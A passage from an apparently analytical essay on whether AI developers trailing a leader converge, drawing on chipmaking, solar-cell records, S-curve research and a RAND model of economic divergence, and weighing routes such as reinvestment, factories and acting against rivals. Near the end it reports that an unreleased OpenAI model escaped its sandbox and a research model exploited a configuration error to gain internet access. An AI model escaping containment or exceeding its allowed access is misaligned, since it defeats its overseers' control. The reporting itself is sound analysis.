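In a hypothetical industry where M is $60 billion, 20 companies can survive if the next step costs $3 billion each, but only three can if it costs $20 billion. Price competition would reduce M, so even fewer could survive. Fishing-out therefore slows the leader, as the catch-up argument requires, but it can also eliminate the followers who were supposed to benefit.

A measure of convergence has to include the companies that gave up. Most of the chipmakers that competed in 2001 are many generations behind and no longer trying to catch up, even though Samsung and TSMC may look close together at a given generation. If AI training runs or experiments became expensive enough, the same could happen to AI developers.

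The leader can also fail at a difficult step. Intel had led the industry for decades and planned to ship 10-nanometre chips in 2016. It tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in one step, without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that later made such fine patterns easier to print. Intel did not reach volume production until 2019. TSMC had taken smaller steps and began volume production of its comparable 7-nanometre process in 2018.

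This case supports the premise that the leader meets the hard problems first. It also goes further than the catch-up argument, because TSMC overtook Intel. But the obstacle was specific to Intel's approach, not a ceiling on the technology, since TSMC went on to 5 nanometres in 2020 and 3 nanometres in 2022.

TSMC also benefited from progress that no chip maker could keep to itself. The Dutch company ASML builds all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and sells them to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. If a developer's AI invented new training methods in-house, no outside supplier would be selling those methods to rivals.

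### Solar cells and a limit that moved

Physicists calculated the maximum efficiency of solar cells long before anyone came near it. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser found that a cell made from a single light-absorbing material like silicon could turn at most about 30% of the energy in sunlight into electricity. Light with too little energy passes through the material unused, and when light has more energy than the material needs, the surplus becomes heat. Later calculations that include losses specific to silicon put its limit at 29.4%.

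| Year | Holder of the silicon record | Efficiency | Distance from 29.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | University of New South Wales | 25.0% | 4.4 points |
| 2014 | Panasonic | 25.6% | 3.8 points |
| 2017 | Kaneka | 26.7% | 2.7 points |
| 2022 | LONGi | 26.8% | 2.6 points |
| 2025 | LONGi | 27.8% | 1.6 points |

The last column gives the most by which a rival using only silicon could beat the record. As that margin shrinks, the best laboratories must end up with similar efficiencies, whatever they do. The time lags were still long, however. It took 15 years for Panasonic to beat the 1999 record by 0.6 points, and five years for LONGi to beat Kaneka's by 0.1 points.

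Engineers then raised the limit with tandem cells, which put a second material on top of the silicon. The upper layer, usually a perovskite, absorbs the high-energy light and lets the rest through, so less energy becomes heat. Two well-matched layers have a theoretical efficiency limit of about 45%. The first cell to combine perovskite and silicon in one piece reached 13.7% in 2015, about half the silicon record. A company that judged tandem cells by that result might have ignored them.

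In 2018 Oxford PV, a company founded to develop perovskites, reached 28.0% efficiency with a perovskite-silicon tandem cell, passing the best silicon cells. Research institutes in Germany, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia then held the tandem record at various times. LONGi took it in late 2023 with 33.9% and raised it to 34.6% in 2024. By then LONGi also held the record for ordinary silicon cells.

Newcomers therefore led at first in tandem cells, but within five years the leader in silicon cells had overtaken them. Its experience with silicon still helped because the lower layer of a tandem is a silicon cell. For a laboratory that worked only with silicon, the change reopened a gap that had almost closed. Such a laboratory could be at most a few percentage points of efficiency behind the best silicon cell, but it was now about seven points or more behind the best tandem. However, these records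 are for small laboratory cells and don't show who can make panels that last 25 years on a roof.

### What research on S-curves found

Business researchers have argued for decades about whether the leader in one technology keeps its lead when a new one replaces it. In *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), the consultant Richard Foster plotted a technology's performance against the effort spent on it. Near the technology's limit, each further dollar brings less improvement, and a rival working on a newer technology gets more for its money. DuPont, for example, kept improving nylon for tyre cords while Celanese moved ahead with polyester. On this account, a ceiling hurts leaders even more than the catch-up argument claims, since followers may overtake them.

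Clayton Christensen's study of disk drives, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), found that companies disagreed about where the limit of the same component lay, and that some kept improving it long after others had given up. A flattening curve could therefore reflect one company's beliefs and methods, as it did at Intel. Switching to a new component early brought no clear advantage, and established companies usually led the switch. Newcomers won when the whole design changed, as with smaller drives that at first appealed to different customers.

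In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested whether technologies improve along an S-curve. They traced 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers. Most did not follow a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed level for long periods and then jumped. Some rival technologies overtook each other several times, while others never did. New technologies came from established companies about as often as from newcomers.

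These findings weaken any forecast that relies on a leader slowing down, and they give little reason to expect that a follower will make the next jump.

None of these technologies did its own research. AlphaZero came closest, because it generated its own training games, but people designed its learning method and found the design that later made Leela stronger. Better chips help engineers design the next generation, but the engineers still have to wait for factories to be built. Human work and construction therefore largely determined how fast the companies progressed.

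Slow improvement kept the gaps small. Silicon cell efficiency rose from 6% in 1954 to 26.7% in 2017, so cells took more than 60 years to cover the middle 80% of the distance to their limit. For a 60-year climb and a five-year lag, the two-curve formula gives a widest gap of about 2.7 percentage points. If the climb had taken five years with the same lag, the gap would have reached 23.5 points, almost the whole distance between the first practical silicon cells and the limit.

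## What a leader can secure before others draw level

Even if followers eventually match the leader's AI, the leader will have spent some time far ahead, about 18 months on the median path calculated earlier. It can keep what it gained in that time only if keeping it doesn't require better AI than everyone else's. A leader that won customers by offering the best model would probably lose many of them, but one that bought most of the world's chip factories would still own those factories.

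### Reinvesting the gains

A leader could earn more from its AI, spend the money on chips and power, and use those to earn still more. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models this process as a competition between two blocs, each a country or a group of countries. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening the gap and the follower can do nothing to restore the balance in time.

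The model tracks how good each bloc's AI is, how much of the economy's work it does (its deployment), and how much hardware and other capital the bloc owns. It measures each gap as the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, two equations decide the outcome:

change in technology gap = learning × deployment gap − diffusion × technology gap

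change in deployment gap = uptake × technology gap − saturation × deployment gap

Learning is how much the experience of using AI improves it, and uptake is how much better AI increases its use. Diffusion and saturation are the rates at which the two gaps would fade by themselves, for example because followers copy the leader or the leader runs out of tasks to automate. The blocs converge if

diffusion × saturation > learning × uptake

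and move apart without limit if the right-hand side is larger. Suppose diffusion and saturation are both 0.2 a year, so that each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. The blocs then converge if learning and uptake are both 0.1, but diverge if both are 0.3. Self-improvement can make diffusion negative, which happens when better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower. In that case the gaps always widen.

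A shortage of chips slows the leader's deployment, but it doesn't guarantee convergence, because the leader can use its higher income to buy more hardware. If investment also responds quickly, the gaps widen when

learning × reinvestment > diffusion × (hardware fading − reinvestment)

where hardware fading is the rate at which a lead in hardware erodes. With diffusion and hardware fading both at 0.2, learning has to exceed 0.6 if reinvestment is 0.05, but only 0.2 if reinvestment is 0.1. Sytsma equates the higher rate of reinvestment with spending about 10% of national income a year on AI infrastructure, as in a wartime mobilisation.

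In a newsletter article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that incomes can diverge while AI capabilities converge, because spreading AI through an economy takes longer than building it. Suppose the leader's technology starts out 2.7 times as good as the follower's and both blocs deploy AI equally, with diffusion set to 0.2, saturation to 0.1, uptake to 0.5 and learning to zero. After five years the leader's technology is only 1.4 times as good, but its income has risen from 2.7 to 4.8 times the follower's. After 20 years the technology is almost equal, but the leader's income is still 1.8 times as high.

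That income gap eventually closes too. For the values Sytsma considers, incomes diverge permanently only if the technology gap also keeps widening, because deployment and hardware sustain the lead by improving the leader's AI.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The table shows the runs in which investment responds quickly.

| Head start | Blocs converge | Leader reaches 100 times the follower's income within 20 years |
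|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% |

In this model, a longer head start makes extreme inequality between the blocs more common but hardly changes how often they converge. The strength of the feedback determines whether the inequality lasts. With a hundredfold income gap and the highest rate of reinvestment, the follower would have to spend its entire output for ten years to match one year of the leader's spending on hardware.

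The percentages are weak evidence of how likely these outcomes are. Sytsma chose the range for technology feedback so that AI progress reinforced itself in about 62% of runs, and all of those diverged. In the remaining runs, more than half of the pairs converged, and only about 5% reached a hundredfold gap. Self-reinforcing progress also continues at full strength for all 20 years, so the model has no software ceiling. If there is a ceiling, the runs without permanent self-reinforcement deserve more weight. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" example, where leads fade quickly and feedback is weak, the blocs soon return to parity.

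Reinvestment is also slow. The median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it, although the fastest runs take about three years. The follower can use that time to respond. Sytsma tested a strong package of measures that slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware, applied once the leader has five times the follower's income. The measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12% of cases with it.

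Sytsma lists many other limitations. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its owners never lose control of it. It leaves out alliances and leaves open whether a bloc with overwhelming income could turn that income into political or military dominance. Nobody has measured how strongly deployment improves AI or how strongly better AI increases deployment.

### Moving on to chips and factories

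Once its software stops improving, the leader can turn to chip design and chip production, which together could add about as many orders of magnitude as software did. Forethought expects a developer to start with whatever brings results soonest. A factory can often start printing a new chip design immediately, whereas a better lithography machine has to be built and installed first. Upgrading factories and printing a large stock of new chips takes many months.

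In one scenario Forethought describes, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows. Hardware progress starts slowly afterwards, so followers can catch up in software in the meantime. In a second scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more, and the resulting AI shortens hardware delays so much that the next acceleration begins before anyone notices a slowdown. A follower waiting for the leader to plateau would then wait a long time.

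The leader in software may not lead in hardware. Forethought thinks a software explosion would most likely happen in the United States and could concentrate power in a single company. Better chip technology would also depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Expanding production would require mines, construction and energy, which could favour China and the Gulf states because they can build quickly and regulate less.

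As with weapons, faster construction can cancel a six-month lead. Sytsma gives a range of 2.5 to 6.5 years for building a chip factory. If the leader's country took 6.5 years and the follower's took 2.5, the follower could start six months later and still finish three and a half years earlier. Those are the extremes, but any difference of more than six months would let the follower finish first.

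A software leader might trade its AI's designs for exclusive rights to a factory's output. Its bargaining position depends on how long the factory's owner expects the lead to last. An owner who expects a second developer to offer equally good designs in six months has little reason to sign a ten-year contract now. But if several factory owners compete, each may sign for fear that another will sign first. The leader could then secure hardware for much longer than its software lead lasts.

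### Acting against rivals

A leader could also try to hold its rivals back. It might buy up scarce chips, hire their best researchers, or persuade its government to restrict exports. At the extreme, it could disable their data centres or seize resources by force. A company would probably need a state's support for this, since it would otherwise also have to overcome its own country's police and army.

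Most of these actions would delay a follower rather than stop it. If a follower is six months behind and loses three months repairing its computers, it ends up nine months behind. To hold the follower at its present level, the leader would have to impose a month of delay every month. Similarly, Fogelson and colleagues argue that if a capability has a maximum and a developer restricted by chip export controls keeps growing its effective compute exponentially, even slowly, the controls delay the developer in reaching that maximum but don't prevent it. A delay can still be decisive if the leader uses the extra time to secure something permanent.

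Nuclear weapons make conquest much harder. Suppose the leader judges retaliation to be 99 times as bad as domination would be good. An attack is then worthwhile only if the chance of preventing retaliation exceeds 99%. If the rival has ten missile submarines at sea and the leader has a 95% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all ten is about 60%. To reach 99% overall, it would need about a 99.9% chance of finding each one.

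That calculation treats each search as independent. A single method for locating every submarine, or for disabling the system that sends their orders, could remove the whole deterrent. But the leader could hardly test such a method fully without starting a war. Nuclear deterrence also protects followers less well against limited sabotage, because a threat to destroy cities over one damaged data centre is hard to believe.

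Followers could also combine their resources. Suppose the leader has 15% of the world's AI computing power and everyone else pools the other 85%. On the median path calculated earlier, the leader's software is about 300 times as efficient as the followers' when the gap is widest, so the leader would still have more than 50 times the coalition's effective compute. After two years the leader's software is only about three times as efficient, and the coalition would have almost twice the leader's effective compute. A coalition could therefore considerably shorten the leader's dominance but might not prevent it. Its members would also have to trust one another with their best methods, and the leader could offer some of them a separate deal.

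### Contests with a single winner

When a prize goes to whoever is ahead, the leader can keep winning it even after its margin has become tiny, unless luck intervenes. Stockfish won the 2025 chess-engine final by 57.5 to 42.5, a modest margin per game. If the games were independent and that score reflected its true strength, Stockfish would win about 98% of such 100-game matches. With an advantage of only 10 Elo points, it would win about 65%. A small edge makes victory nearly certain if the contest is long enough, but the follower has a real chance in a short one.

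Whether a leader keeps what it has won after others catch up depends on how often they can compete for it. A patent can last 20 years, and an industry may use the same technical standard for decades. A company that secures either one a month before its rivals can benefit from it long after losing the technical lead. With an annual contract, followers can compete again every year. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a small increase in compute may be enough for a competitor to overtake the leader.

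Whoever awards a prize, such as a government contract, can also change the rules for winning it. A government that doesn't want to depend on one developer can split a contract between two, even if one has a slightly better model. The leader's position is safest when its gains don't depend on anyone else's decision to award them and it can defend them alone.

### Why a lead may go unused

A leader may not know how far ahead it is, because it can't test its rivals' unreleased models. Suppose it needs four months to secure a permanent advantage and estimates its lead at six months, with a standard error of three. There is then about a one-in-four chance that the true lead is too short. The leader could gather more evidence, but if doing so took two months, it would have no time to spare even if the estimate was right. Followers face a similar problem. Sytsma warns that by the time they have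 definitive evidence that the leader has a decisive advantage, they may be unable to respond.

Rivals that expect the leader to dominate them might attack before it can do so. The leader may therefore prefer to reassure them by sharing access or accepting inspections.

Developers may also stop because they don't trust their own systems. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again because a research model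 had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October after the company had tightened its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

In early December 2026, Anthropic was still delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the decision to postpone this stage by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. *Anthropic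 delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety and related projects.

A six-week delay is a substantial concession if, as Amodei says, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would halve a three-month lead if competitors continued at full speed. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will recover some of the lost time. Amodei also said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

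These pauses are good evidence that developers sometimes give up part of a lead for safety, but weaker evidence that a developer with overwhelming superiority would decline to use it. Neither company had such superiority, and postponing a training run is different from leaving a finished capability unused. Employees can also refuse to take part in a plan they oppose, but a developer that has automated its research needs fewer of them.

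Agreements could reduce the disadvantage of restraint by applying it to everyone. Amodei wants American law to require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators inside companies. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails. According to UA.News, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

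An agreed cap on capabilities would be an artificial ceiling, and followers that kept advancing would catch up with a leader that had stopped there. A pause that begins for everyone on the same day would keep the leader ahead for as long as it lasts, so followers have more reason to accept a cap. Either agreement would need inspections, since a developer that secretly continued could open a new gap. American law alone wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are at most 6 to 12 months behind in most cases.

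The table compares the routes to a lasting advantage. The times listed for acting against rivals are rough judgments because they depend heavily on how well the rivals can resist.

| Route | Time needed | Would convergence in AI undo the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvesting income | About 10 to 15 years for a hundredfold income gap in RAND's median runs | Eventually, but a smaller income gap could last for decades |
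| Better chip technology | Many months | Yes, once followers can buy or make equally good chips |
| More chip factories | Years | No, but the owner may not be the software leader |
| Disabling a rival's project | Days to months | Yes, once the rival rebuilds, unless the leader keeps interfering |
| Seizing resources or territory | Weeks to years | No, if the leader can still defend them against equally good AI |
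| Winning a single lasting prize | Until the award | No, until the patent, contract or standard expires |
| Winning a repeated contest | One round at a time | Only once followers match the leader closely enough for luck to decide, or overtake it |
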